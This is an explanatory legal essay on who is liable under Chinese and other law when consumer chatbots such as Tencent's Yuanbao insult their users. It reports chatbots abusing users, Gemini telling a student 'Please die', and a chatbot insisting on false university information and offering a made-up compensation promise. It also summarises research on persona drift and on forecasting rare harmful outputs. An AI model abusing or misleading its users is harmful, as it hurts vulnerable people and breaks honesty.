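# Legal liability when a consumer chatbot insults or demeans its user

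## What happens when a chatbot insults its user, and which legal questions follow?

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers members of the public in ordinary language, usually through a phone app or website. People use chatbots to fix code, draft letters, make pictures, or keep them company. Sometimes a chatbot insults its user, meaning that it produces words that demean them, whether or not the words state a fact or anyone else sees them. A person or company is liable for the insult if the law requires them to answer for it, for instance by paying compensation or apologizing. Most of the law that might impose liability developed around human speakers and defective goods. A chatbot's output doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody chose the words, but a company built and offered the product that generated them.

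### The Yuanbao incidents and their forerunners

Tencent, a Chinese games and social media company, offers a chatbot called Yuanbao inside its messaging app WeChat, and tens of millions of people use it every day. In early January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan wrote on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had abused him when he asked for help with code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told him to "get lost" and "go use a plugin yourself". Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, quotes a translation of a longer reply, which accused the user of wasting other people's time every day. The Star's *It's HAL out there* reports that Yuanbao abused him twice within two hours. The user published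 screenshots and a screen recording, but TechNode wrote of recordings from several users, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

Tencent apologised in the comments under the post, blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", and announced an internal investigation and improvements to the model. Citing its system logs, it also said that the user had done nothing to trigger the replies and that no human had written them. The latter claim answered a rumour on Chinese social media that a member of staff had typed the insults. Whether a human wrote them also matters in law, because courts are used to deciding whether employers are liable when employees abuse customers, but abuse by a model raises a new question.

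About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a greeting image and, dissatisfied with the results, kept asking for changes. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that he gave about five commands and that, by his account, none contained a prohibited word. The early images were poor but harmless. The last one replaced the wish for a happy new year and a smooth career with a vulgar insult to his mother. TechNode reported that Tencent attributed this to abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation, said it had corrected the problem, and apologised again.

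The public record consists of users' screenshots and the company's own statements. Tencent's statement that the January user was not to blame is easy to believe, because the company had little to gain from saying so. The word "anomaly" is less informative, because it describes how rare the output is without explaining its cause. By February, Tencent knew that its product could produce such output, which may matter when a court asks what care the company took.

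In a harsher case in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini sent a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan a message that called him a burden on society and ended "Please die. Please." He had been using it for homework on the problems of ageing adults. Google told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The student's sister, who was sitting beside him, thought "non-sensical" understated the danger, and said that someone alone and already considering self-harm might have read the same message.

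In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly posted vulgar replies to users' questions on the social network X. According to AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025), the abuse was aimed at President Erdoğan, his late mother and other public figures rather than the users. A Turkish court blocked some of the content, which was the country's first such ban on an AI tool according to The New Arab's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan*. Defamation and insult law traditionally deals with abuse of a third party in front of an audience, and mostly does not cover abuse of the user in a private chat.

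### How a language model comes to produce abuse

Given the conversation so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing, which includes quarrels and sneers. They then train it further, on selected conversations and human ratings, to respond like a polite and helpful assistant. This second stage makes abuse unlikely, but the model can still produce it.

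In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly that second stage holds. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. One main direction in that activity separated the default assistant from the other characters. They concluded that training steers a model towards the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

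Then there is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular request draws out a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found that many requests have a small one that is not zero. If *n* requests have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is

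1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose, for illustration, that every request to a popular chatbot carries a one-in-ten-million chance of an insult. A test of 1,000 requests would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of revealing the fault. With ten million requests a day, the chance that at least one user is insulted is about 63% over a day and above 99.9% over a week. Real requests vary widely in risk, and Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. They used this finding to forecast from small tests. With 900 test requests, 86% of their forecasts of misuse at 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. They studied dangerous chemistry and power-seeking rather than insults, but the arithmetic is the same. It somewhat weakens Tencent's explanation, because an output that is a low-probability anomaly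 in each conversation can be almost certain to occur somewhere among all the conversations a company handles.

Both Yuanbao users had been asking for one change after another, so the length of the conversations may have been a cause. Every reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one departure from the usual tone can lead to more. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the personality the provider specified, and cites an earlier experiment in which a model conversing with itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. Drift is a weaker explanation for the January incident than it may seem, because it depends on the subject of the conversation. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, and the models stayed close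 to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted when the user disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI.

Repeated rejection is a better match. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers repeatedly rejected a model's answers. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's open model Gemma 27B contained strongly negative emotional language, and the average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1%. The study measured expressed distress, some of it self-deprecating, rather than contempt for the user. Still, it shows that repeated rejection can change the tone of some models but not others, which makes the choice of model relevant to what a careful company would do. Li cites an industry analyst who had a simpler guess, that Yuanbao's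 training data contained rude notes programmers had written to each other. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the model.

Sometimes the conversation is already hostile before the chatbot replies. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT the transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces, turn by turn, and asked for the most plausible next reply. ChatGPT's replies were milder than the human ones and relied more on sarcasm and other implied rudeness (27% of its turns, against 9% of the human turns). They also grew ruder as the argument went on, by about one point on the researchers' scale every 15 turns, and eventually included threats and swearing. Tantucci and Culpeper see a conflict between imitating people and following politeness training. That may be right, but ChatGPT was writing lines for an angry person in someone else's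 argument, so the experiment is better evidence about scripted hostility than about a chatbot insulting its own user.

Users also ask for rudeness by requesting a sarcastic character or a comic "roast" of themselves. The model is then following an instruction, and problems arise when its output goes beyond what the user requested. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's distance from the assistant persona and its rate of harmful answers on the next turn. When they limited how far the model's internal activity could move from that persona, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. A claimant might cite such a technique to argue that the company could have done more, although the researchers did not measure its effect on insults.

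### How often it happens

Chatbot conversations are private and the companies hold the logs, so outside researchers rely on what users choose to publish or on their own experiments. The largest collection of real examples concerns Replika, a companion chatbot designed for continuing emotional interaction rather than single tasks. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from 10,149 users of a Reddit forum, covering 2017 to 2023. Researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand and a language model coded the rest. Of 10,314 harmful instances, 658 (6.4%) were verbal abuse, equivalent to a little under 2% of the whole collection.

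Neither percentage measures how often Replika abused its users, because people post the startling exchanges, the category includes abuse aimed at third parties, and the software is old. The study is more useful for the kinds of harm it distinguishes. It found 1,358 instances of "disregard", in which the chatbot dismissed the user's feelings or needs, twice as many as of verbal abuse. When one user wanted to talk about feelings, the chatbot answered, "Nah, I'd rather not". A filter for bad language would miss a chatbot that belittles someone for weeks without swearing.

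Researchers studying newer general-purpose models mostly provoke the chatbot and record how it responds. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held 448 five-turn conversations with eight model configurations in July 2026. In 384 of them, a simulated user moved from an ordinary request to sustained abuse. The models ended 62 of these abusive conversations outright on the last turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in half of its abusive conversations, and four other configurations never did. In the rest, the models paused, objected to the tone or carried on with the task. The researchers did not code whether the models insulted the user back, so the study does not show how often that happened.

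*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its chatbots held 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online, and the researchers closely analysed 150 of the conversations. Some participants tried to demean the bots, which never replied in anger, though a few people found them condescending. This is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but even if the 150 were a random sample, finding no insults among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, far above one in ten million. Unprovoked insults from mainstream assistants are probably rare, but these studies do not support a more precise estimate.

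Access to logs would not be enough to settle the matter, because automatic detectors can overcount hostility. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured users' abuse of chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from 2023. Automatic detectors flagged 3.0% of user turns as hostile. After checking samples and correcting for false alarms, the researchers lowered the estimate to 0.90%. The conversations came from a site where people go to test models, so the rate may differ elsewhere. A court that receives a provider's automatic count of insulting outputs should expect errors of a similar size.

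### Who can sue whom, and for what

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant caused harm to an interest that the law protects. Under *fault liability*, the claimant must also show that the defendant acted intentionally or without reasonable care. *Strict liability*, which applies to many defective products, removes that last requirement. The injured person has to prove the defect, but the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The difference is large for chatbots because hardly any company intends its product to swear at customers. A claim based on fault will therefore depend on the company's testing, filters, monitoring, and response to earlier complaints.

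Damages are money a court orders the defendant to pay. They are easiest to assess when the victim has suffered a financial loss, such as lost wages or the cost of treatment. An insulted user often has no such loss, and legal systems disagree about when to award damages for hurt feelings alone. Some offer other remedies, such as an order to stop or an apology.

They also disagree about what an insult injures. *Reputation* is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Defamation law protects it, and requires a false statement that lowers that standing and its publication, meaning communication to at least one person other than the target. *Dignity* is a person's claim to respect, which an insult can offend even without an audience. Many civil-law countries group these interests with rights in one's name, likeness and privacy as personality rights. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Tencent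 Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, already describes the New Year's Eve image as a violation of the user's personality rights, but the entry was written by AI software and has no legal weight.

Nobody can sue the chatbot itself, because software is not a legal person and cannot own money, owe a debt or be a party in court. When an account named Yuanbao apologised under the users' posts, the apology was legally Tencent's. The possible defendants are the provider, which offers the chatbot to the public, and the developer, which trained the underlying model. One company may be both. Yuanbao offers Tencent's own Hunyuan model alongside a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. If Hunyuan produced an insult, Tencent is both provider and developer. If DeepSeek's model produced it, Tencent chose and deployed a product whose training it did not control,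 and each company may blame the other.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases make it possible to put the same facts to different legal systems.

**Test case A** is based on the January incident. A man politely asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet, and it replies that he is an idiot who wastes everyone's time. Only he sees the reply, so his reputation is intact. He is upset for an evening but suffers no other loss. He therefore needs a law that protects dignity or feelings for their own sake. Did the provider fail to take reasonable care, or can an occasional insult occur despite all reasonable care? If he wins, can he be awarded anything beyond an apology or a refund?

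**Test case B** involves a companion chatbot and a lonely woman who talks to it every night. Over several weeks its replies tell her that she is tiresome and that her friends are right to avoid her. A doctor then diagnoses depression. The injured interest is now health, which legal systems protect far more readily, and there are treatment costs to claim. The difficulty moves to proof. Her illness may have had other causes, or may have begun before the conversations did. What the provider could see in its logs, and whether it knew that she was vulnerable, will bear on fault. (The lawsuits over the companion service Character.AI allege much graver harm, including deaths.)

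In **test case C**, the user uploads a photograph and requests a merciless roast. The first jokes are about his haircut, but later ones mock a disability he had mentioned in passing. He agreed to some mockery, and the provider chose to let the chatbot roast users, so the dispute is over how far his consent went and who should have set its limits. Zhang and colleagues classify harmful exchanges partly by whether the human or the AI started them. A court may well do something similar, and reduce or refuse damages because the user invited mockery.

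In **test case D**, the insult also reaches third parties. A shop owner has a chatbot make a New Year card. In the final version, an obscenity has replaced the greeting, but she doesn't notice and sends the card to 200 customers. Some of them think she wrote it and stop buying from her. She loses a measurable amount of trade and her reputation suffers, and the customers have been insulted as well. But she sent the card herself. The case raises three separate questions: whether the provider published anything, whether her failure to check the image breaks or weakens the chain of causation, and whether she can recover her lost trade. She could win on one and lose on another.

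## Which right does such an insult infringe under China's Civil Code?

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, devotes one of its seven books to personality rights. Peng and Li (2025) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Institutional Expression of Independent Innovation in Personality Rights Law* that no other civil code has this structure. An insulted user therefore has a written list of rights, but choosing among them is difficult. The code mentions insults only in its rules on reputation, which depends on what other people think, and nobody else is present in a private chat. Its protection of dignity does not obviously require an audience, but is worded very generally.

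### The rights on offer

Article 990, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020), first lists named rights, including life, health, name, likeness, reputation, honour and privacy. "Honour" here means honorary titles and awards, so a user whom a chatbot calls an idiot cannot rely on it. A second paragraph adds that natural persons, as opposed to companies, have "other personality rights and interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity". Article 109, in the code's general part, also protects the liberty and dignity of natural persons. Chinese lawyers call this catch-all the general personality right.

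Article 1024 forbids any organisation or individual to infringe a person's reputation by insult, defamation or similar means. It defines reputation as "a social evaluation of the moral character, prestige, talent, and credit" of that person. An insult, however rude, therefore infringes this article only if it damages other people's opinion of the person insulted.

Article 998 applies to every personality right except life, bodily integrity and health. It requires courts to consider the occupations of both sides, the reach of the act, the degree of fault, and the act's purpose, method and consequences. For minor insults, it matters a good deal whether courts use these factors to decide if a provider is liable at all, or only to decide what it owes. Xu Wei (2025), in *On Damages for Infringement by Generative AI Service Providers*, applies the factors to both questions and cites Wang Liming,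 one of China's best-known civil-law scholars, in support.

Zhu Xiaofeng reaches a similar conclusion in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (2026). For ordinary fault liability under Article 1165, courts check for elements such as harm, causation and fault, whereas under Article 998 they weigh interests. Zhu proposes that courts combine the two methods when deciding whether liability arises. Zhu writes about false information about people, but the same approach to insults would let a court hold that a single rude sentence is too slight to count as an infringement if only one person saw it and nobody intended it.

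### Has anyone's opinion of the user fallen?

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, gives the fullest answer in *On Generative Artificial Intelligence's Tort Liability for Infringement of Right to Reputation* (2026). He treats a chatbot's output as the provider's own act, so the user can sue the provider. But he argues that injury to a person's sense of honour, meaning their own feeling of worth, is not injury to reputation. For reputation to be injured, he says, the words must reach at least one third party, and he again cites Wang on the number. If a chatbot's words about a user go only to that user, the provider has in principle not published them.

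Some American writers on AI defamation disagree. They argue that anyone can use the chatbot, so a falsehood it produced for one person will probably appear for others, and a court may treat it as published. Cheng replies that users type different prompts, the system adapts to them, and developers keep changing it. He makes exceptions where someone else has seen the words or is quite likely to, for instance because the claimant is a public figure.

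The American argument is even weaker for insults than for false factual claims. If training leads a model to falsely link an actor to tax evasion, anyone who asks about the actor may get the same answer. Yuanbao's insults to Jianghan, however, contained no information about him that a stranger could retrieve. Another user might well receive the same abuse, but it would be about that user.

Xu argues that a chatbot's output damages a person's reputation only if readers believe it, and that an on-screen warning that answers may be wrong gives them a reason not to. Because people increasingly trust chatbots anyway, Xu would let courts treat a false output as initial evidence of harm, which the provider could then rebut. This approach is sensible for a false accusation of theft, but it does little for a user whom a chatbot has told to get lost, because that insult contains no claim to believe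 or disbelieve.

The user could create an audience for the insult by posting screenshots, as Jianghan did on RedNote. In Cheng's view, a claimant who does this has deliberately damaged his own reputation, and the provider is not liable for that damage. The rule is reasonable, but it is awkward here because Tencent's apology appeared in the comments under Jianghan's post.

Chinese courts also consider whether others saw the insult when one person insults another. Xu Mei, Yuan and Lü (2024) reported a dispute between two members of a gym in Quzhou, one of whom called the other "brain-dead", "mad dog" and "half-wit" in the members' WeChat group and posted similar remarks elsewhere online. The judge considered this an infringement of reputation, because it could easily lead other members and even strangers to speculate about the target and misjudge him. The insults were not obviously worse than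 Yuanbao's, but other people had read them. After mediation, the defendant deleted the posts and apologised in court, and the claimant withdrew the case, so there was no judgment.

In a Zaozhuang case, the defendant set up a 90-member fan group to attack a livestreamer and used AI to turn the streamer's picture into a funeral portrait. The posts named nobody. According to Huanqiu's *Does abusing someone online without naming them count as infringement?*, the court held that a post can infringe without naming its target if the audience can tell who the target is and the target's social standing falls as a result.

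### Dignity without an audience

The closest Chinese ruling on abuse sent only to its target appears in the Beijing Internet Court's *Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sun used AI software to turn the profile photo of a fellow member of a WeChat photography group into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes, then posted it to the group. The target objected several times, but Sun went on to make pictures showing a bared chest and a deformed body with wooden legs and three arms, and sent them to the target in private messages.

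The court assessed the group post and the private messages separately. It found that the post infringed the target's likeness and reputation, because group members recognised the person and began an improper discussion. The pictures sent in the private messages were bound to humiliate the target, so they infringed the target's dignity and therefore the general personality right. The court ordered Sun to apologise publicly and pay damages for mental distress, and neither side appealed.

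This is very nearly the argument that the user in test case A needs, since the court found an infringement where nobody but the target had seen the pictures. The facts were much worse, however. Sun acted on purpose, carried on after the target objected, and used sexualised pictures of a recognisable person. The court also awarded damages for the whole course of conduct, so we can't tell what it would have awarded for the private messages alone. Another court could accept the principle and still find that one rude reply from a machine is not an infringement. The ruling is a typical case, which guides Chinese courts but does not bind them, as China IP Law Update explains in *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

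In the AI companion case, also in the Beijing Internet Court's collection, the defendant was a company that ran a phone app for household bookkeeping. Users could create an "AI companion" in the app and choose its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many users chose a celebrity, identified in the judgment as He, and uploaded He's photographs. The company's algorithms sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. Users could also "train" a companion by uploading phrases, portraits and animated expressions, which other users helped to review. During conversations, the software sent users stickers of He's face and flirtatious lines to make them feel they were dealing with the real person.

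He had not agreed to any of it. The court found that the company had infringed He's name, likeness and general personality right, the last because the simulated relationship violated He's interests in dignity and personal freedom. It rejected the company's argument, in effect, that users had created the content. The company's rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged those users, so the court treated it as a content provider and not a neutral technical service. The court ordered the company to apologise publicly and pay for distress and economic loss. The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

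The Supreme People's Court later chose the case as one of nine model rulings on personality rights (Yu, 2022, *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*). The case therefore carries more weight than the WeChat dispute, and it helps an insulted user argue that a company can infringe dignity through a product's design. It helps less with the insult itself, because the plaintiff was not a user of the app and the lines the app sent were flirtatious. The company harmed him by taking over his identity without permission, rather than by treating him with contempt.

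Scholars also disagree about what dignity means in Article 990. In *A Constitutional Interpretation of the General Personality Right*, Liu Shuchen (2024) criticizes other scholars for adopting the German concept of human dignity wholesale. Liu starts from the Chinese constitution and reads dignity as protecting how a person appears in society, including their social standing. This reading brings dignity closer to reputation and makes it hard to cover an insult that no one else witnesses.

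It may not go that far, for three reasons. Article 38 of the constitution forbids insulting citizens by any means and doesn't mention an audience. The Beijing court relied on humiliation, which a person can suffer alone. And Article 1010 of the Civil Code gives a claim to anyone sexually harassed through words or pictures, whether or not others are present, so the code sometimes protects people from words addressed only to them. A private insult can probably infringe dignity in China, but it is unsettled how bad the insult has to be.

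Such an insult is less likely to infringe the right to privacy. Article 1033 forbids disturbing someone's private life by phone, text or instant message, but here the user opened the conversation and asked for an answer. A privacy claim would fit a case in which a companion chatbot sends abusive messages unprompted.

### An order to stop, an apology or money

Article 995 entitles the victim to demand that the infringer stop, undo the effects, restore the victim's reputation or apologise. No limitation period applies to these demands. Cheng adds that an order to stop an infringement or remove a danger requires neither fault nor actual damage. A claimant seeking damages must prove fault.

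An order to stop is therefore the easiest remedy to argue for, but a single insult is already over, so the user would have to show a danger of repetition. The danger to that user is tiny, even if the chatbot is almost certain to insult someone else within a week. A provider also cannot promise that a model will never be rude again. Xu accepts this limit for infringing content generally, and would require providers to take the necessary measures but not to guarantee the result.

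Article 997 lets courts order someone to stop an infringement that is under way or about to begin, if delay would cause irreparable harm. Zhu Wei, a media-law scholar in Beijing, complained in Xinmin Weekly's *The Evil of Online Abuse* (2023) that victims ask for such orders but courts do not grant them. The woman in test case B, whose companion chatbot belittles her night after night, would have a stronger case for such an order, although the provider would no doubt answer that she could close the app.

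An apology suits a single insult better. Under Article 1000, it must be proportionate to how the infringer acted and how far the effects spread, so an insult in a private chat calls for a private apology. If the infringer refuses to apologize, the court may publish the judgment at the infringer's expense.

A Beijing ruling of April 2024 suggests that a court can order a company to apologise even if it was not at fault. A company had sold software that imitated the voice of a man named Yin without his permission, and another company had bought it in good faith and built it into its own product. According to a summary by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2025), the buyer was not at fault and owed no damages, but the court still ordered it to apologise. The two companies that had processed the voice without authorisation had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan.

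Damages for mental distress are harder to get, because Article 1183 allows them only if the infringement caused serious mental harm. Scholars disagree about whether to keep that threshold, but Xu reports that both sides would deny damages for trivial distress. Hong Guosheng (2024) argues in *The Civil Code's System of Compensation for Mental Harm* that "serious" should have a different meaning when the victim sues under Article 996 for a breach of contract that injured a personality right. For tort claims, a Supreme People's Court interpretation lists six factors that determine the amount: the defendant's fault; the purpose, method and setting of the act; its consequences; the defendant's gains; the defendant's ability to pay; and local living standards. Xu uses the first three to decide whether the harm was serious.

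### Do Xu's reasons hold for an insult to the user?

Xu concludes that AI providers should pay low damages, usually none for distress, and should not have to apologise. The provider was at most negligent when the chatbot produced the words, because it wanted to provide a service and could not foresee the particular output. Its fault becomes more serious only if it ignores a complaint. The conversation was private, so few people saw the words. A language model imitates human expression without understanding it, so what it says about a person is not a human judgment, and labels and warnings soften the effect on readers. If a correction is needed, the provider can send one to the users who saw the false output, so an apology is unnecessary.

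Xu was thinking mainly of people whose reputation or private information is compromised in someone else's conversation. For them, a small audience means a small injury. When a chatbot insults its own user, the only person who sees the insult is the person it can hurt. Limited reach still matters, because a public insult is usually worse, but it can't show that the victim was barely affected.

The warning that answers may be inaccurate also helps the provider less here. It gives readers a reason to check a claim about someone's criminal record, but an insult contains little to check. Xu's point about machines is stronger. Many people will shrug off abuse once they know that nobody meant it, and Tencent had good reason to deny quickly that an employee had typed its chatbot's replies. Someone who has treated a companion chatbot as a friend for months may find the abuse harder to shrug off.

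Xu is right about fault for the first occurrence. Sun meant to humiliate someone and Tencent did not, which is the main reason the WeChat case may not apply here. Fault was less clear by February, after public complaints in January. How far earlier complaints raise the standard of care in negligence could change the result on damages.

Xu's weakest argument is the one against apologies, which fails in most cases of simple rudeness. It assumes that a correction can replace an apology, but when a chatbot calls its user an idiot, there is no fact to correct and no other reader who needs a correction. Without an apology, the user would usually have no practical remedy. The voice ruling also weakens the claim that apologies are mainly for deliberate wrongs. Xu's view on damages for distress still holds in those cases of simple rudeness.

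In the same article, Xu proposes fixed statutory damages for people who cannot prove their loss, which might help some users. During the drafting of China's personal information law, some participants suggested 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim, but legislators declined because a single leak can involve so many people. Xu doesn't expect that many claims at once from chatbots, because they produce infringing content one conversation at a time. But the proposal covers only financial loss that is real and hard to calculate. A user who was upset but lost no money would get nothing unless legislators extended it to hurt feelings.

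### The spreadsheet and the New Year card

In test case A, the reputation claim fails because nobody but the user saw the reply. The dignity claim could go either way. Most of the Article 998 factors favour the provider: one reader, no intention to insult, a useful purpose and slight consequences. But the man was polite, the abuse was gratuitous, and it came from a commercial service that he was using as intended. Even if a court found infringement, it is very unlikely to find serious mental harm in an evening's annoyance, so the most he can realistically expect is an apology.

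Test case D has an audience, because 200 customers have seen the card. Some of them believe that the shop owner chose the obscenity and think less of her, although it is not about her. A court would have to treat this as one of the "similar means" in Article 1024, which seems a small step. The harder objection is that she sent the card herself. Cheng would deny a claim to someone who deliberately spreads false output about themselves, and he notes that the terms of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek require users to check what they publish. But she was only careless and did not intend to harm herself. Under the code, a victim's intent to cause the harm removes liability (Article 1174), while a victim's fault can only reduce it (Article 1173). She therefore seems more likely to receive reduced damages than none, if she can prove that the provider was at fault.

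The remedies that were useless in test case A can help here. The provider can issue a statement that its chatbot produced the obscenity, and she can forward it to her customers. Article 1182 allows compensation for financial loss caused by an infringement of personality rights, measured by the victim's loss or the infringer's gain, or set by the court if neither is clear. Her accounts should show what she lost, but she would still have to show that the card caused the lost sales. If the shop is a company, it can sue over its reputation but not over its dignity, which Article 990 protects only for natural persons.

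If she had noticed the obscenity and kept the card to herself, she would be in the same position as the user in test case A. The man in Xi'an was also in that position when Yuanbao put an insult to his mother into his New Year greeting. His mother's reputation claim may be stronger than his in one respect, because a third party, her son, read an insult about her, but a stock obscenity is unlikely to have lowered his opinion of her.

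## When is the provider at fault in a Chinese court?

To win damages, an insulted user must prove that the provider was at fault, but Chinese courts have only begun to work out what reasonable care means for a chatbot provider. The Hangzhou Internet Court addressed the question in December 2025, in a case about a wrong answer, not an insult. The Supreme People's Court issued general guidance on AI disputes in September 2026.

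### A wrong answer about a university

A man named Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025, and on 29 June he asked it about applying to a university. According to Zhejiang Legal News's *China's first tort suit over a generative AI "hallucination"* (2026), it gave him wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it and complained, it insisted that the campus existed and proposed that he receive 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. After he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

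Liang argued that the answer had misled him, that he had missed a chance to apply, and that he had spent time and money checking the facts and pursuing his claim. He also relied on the promise of compensation. The company replied that a model's output was not a declaration of the company's intentions, that it had taken due care, and that he had lost nothing.

The court first found that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to convey an offer of its own and had never shown that it was willing to be bound by the model's output. Ordinary business practice also gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

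A promise binds a company because the company meant to be bound, but a tort requires no such intention. This weakens the argument a provider might make that if the chatbot's promise was not the company's, its abuse is not the company's either. Cheng attributes output to the provider because it controls the data, the algorithms and the model. He notes that if the people who label training data have insulting attitudes, a model trained on their labels can carry that risk. The industry analyst's guess that Yuanbao had learned from programmers' rude notes is similar.

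### Why the court called it a service

The court held that the chatbot was a service, the term used in the 2023 Interim Measures, and not a product under China's Product Quality Law, which could have made the company behind it strictly liable for defects. It therefore applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The court gave four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there is no workable standard for inspecting its quality. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information. Strict liability might also burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, a judge who heads one of the court's divisions, commented alongside the newspaper's report that a fault standard can develop with the technology.

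The point about inspection is stronger for inaccurate answers than for insults. Nobody could check a chatbot's answers on every subject, but it is easy to state the standard that a chatbot should not abuse a user who asks politely. Testing whether a chatbot meets that standard is harder, because a small test will almost never reveal a very rare fault. The court's doubts about control therefore apply to insults too, though less strongly.

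Some scholars would draw the line between products and services differently. *Legislative Updates on AI Product Liability* argues that products can be intangible and can include the information an AI system outputs, and that the law should separate products from services type by type. Xu would generally apply product rules once a company builds the model into a physical device such as a humanoid robot. Under Xu's approach, a talking toy that calls a child stupid could face stricter rules than an app that generates the same sentence, even though the toy's physical form adds nothing to the insult.

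### What reasonable care required

Liang claimed a purely economic loss, with no injury to his body, property or personality rights, so the court could not infer from the loss itself that the company had acted unlawfully. To hold the conduct unlawful, it needed to find that the company had breached a duty of care. An insulted user has a stronger case on this point because dignity is a personality right, although a court can still decide under Article 998 that the insult was too slight to infringe it.

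The court said the duty of care is adjustable, because the technology is changing quickly and people use it for almost everything, and divided the duty into three parts. The provider must strictly review "toxic", harmful and unlawful content that the law prohibits. It must tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and give a specific, timely warning when someone's major interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual techniques to make the service reliable, but need not guarantee that every answer is correct.

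The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and bases its answer on them. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that the model had completed the required security assessment and filing, and that the company produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault. It also found no damage, because Liang had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and no causation, because the wrong information had not materially affected his decision. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

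Much of this evidence would not help a provider whose chatbot swears at people. A notice that answers may be inaccurate doesn't warn users about abuse, and looking up documents makes answers more accurate but not more polite. The layers of safeguards would matter if the company had designed some of them to catch abusive language.

CTILS reports that the court also expected services for psychological counselling or emotional companionship to meet higher technical requirements. A provider might therefore be negligent if its companion chatbot insults a user, but not if its office assistant says the same thing.

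### Does the stricter duty cover insults?

The duty to review prohibited content seems to give an insulted user the best chance of proving fault, since "toxic" is the usual word in machine learning for abusive language. Cheng, who also commented on the case for Zhejiang Legal News, reads this part of the judgment as imposing a duty of result, under which the provider is at fault once its chatbot has generated unlawful information. If an insult fell under that rule, the user would need little more than a screenshot to prove fault.

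The duty covers only content that the law prohibits. The 2023 Interim Measures require providers to respect other people's personality rights and not to harm their mental health. A private insult breaches those requirements only if it infringes a right or does harm, which is what the man in test case A has to establish, so relying on them is circular. Article 1024 of the Civil Code bans insults, but Cheng defines an insult under that article as an intentional attack on someone's reputation, and a provider whose chatbot malfunctions normally has no such intent. An obscenity like the one on the New Year greeting is closer than "get lost" to the content that Chinese law bans outright.

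Cheng's position is also unclear. In his March 2026 article, he describes the statutory duties to prevent false, harmful and unlawful output as duties of means, which a provider fulfils by taking the steps the law requires, even if bad content still gets through. He explains there that a duty of result amounts to strict liability. The two positions are compatible only if some especially serious content falls outside the general rule, and it isn't obvious that rudeness would count as such content.

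The Hangzhou court wrote of a strict duty to *review*, which is less than a guarantee. Liang's case involved no prohibited content, so the judges did not have to decide whether a provider is liable when a careful review misses something. Always holding the provider liable would bring back the strict liability they had just rejected, partly because providers cannot fully control their models. The more plausible reading is that a provider must screen more carefully for abuse than for factual errors, but isn't automatically liable for every insult it misses.

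### The Supreme Court's guidance

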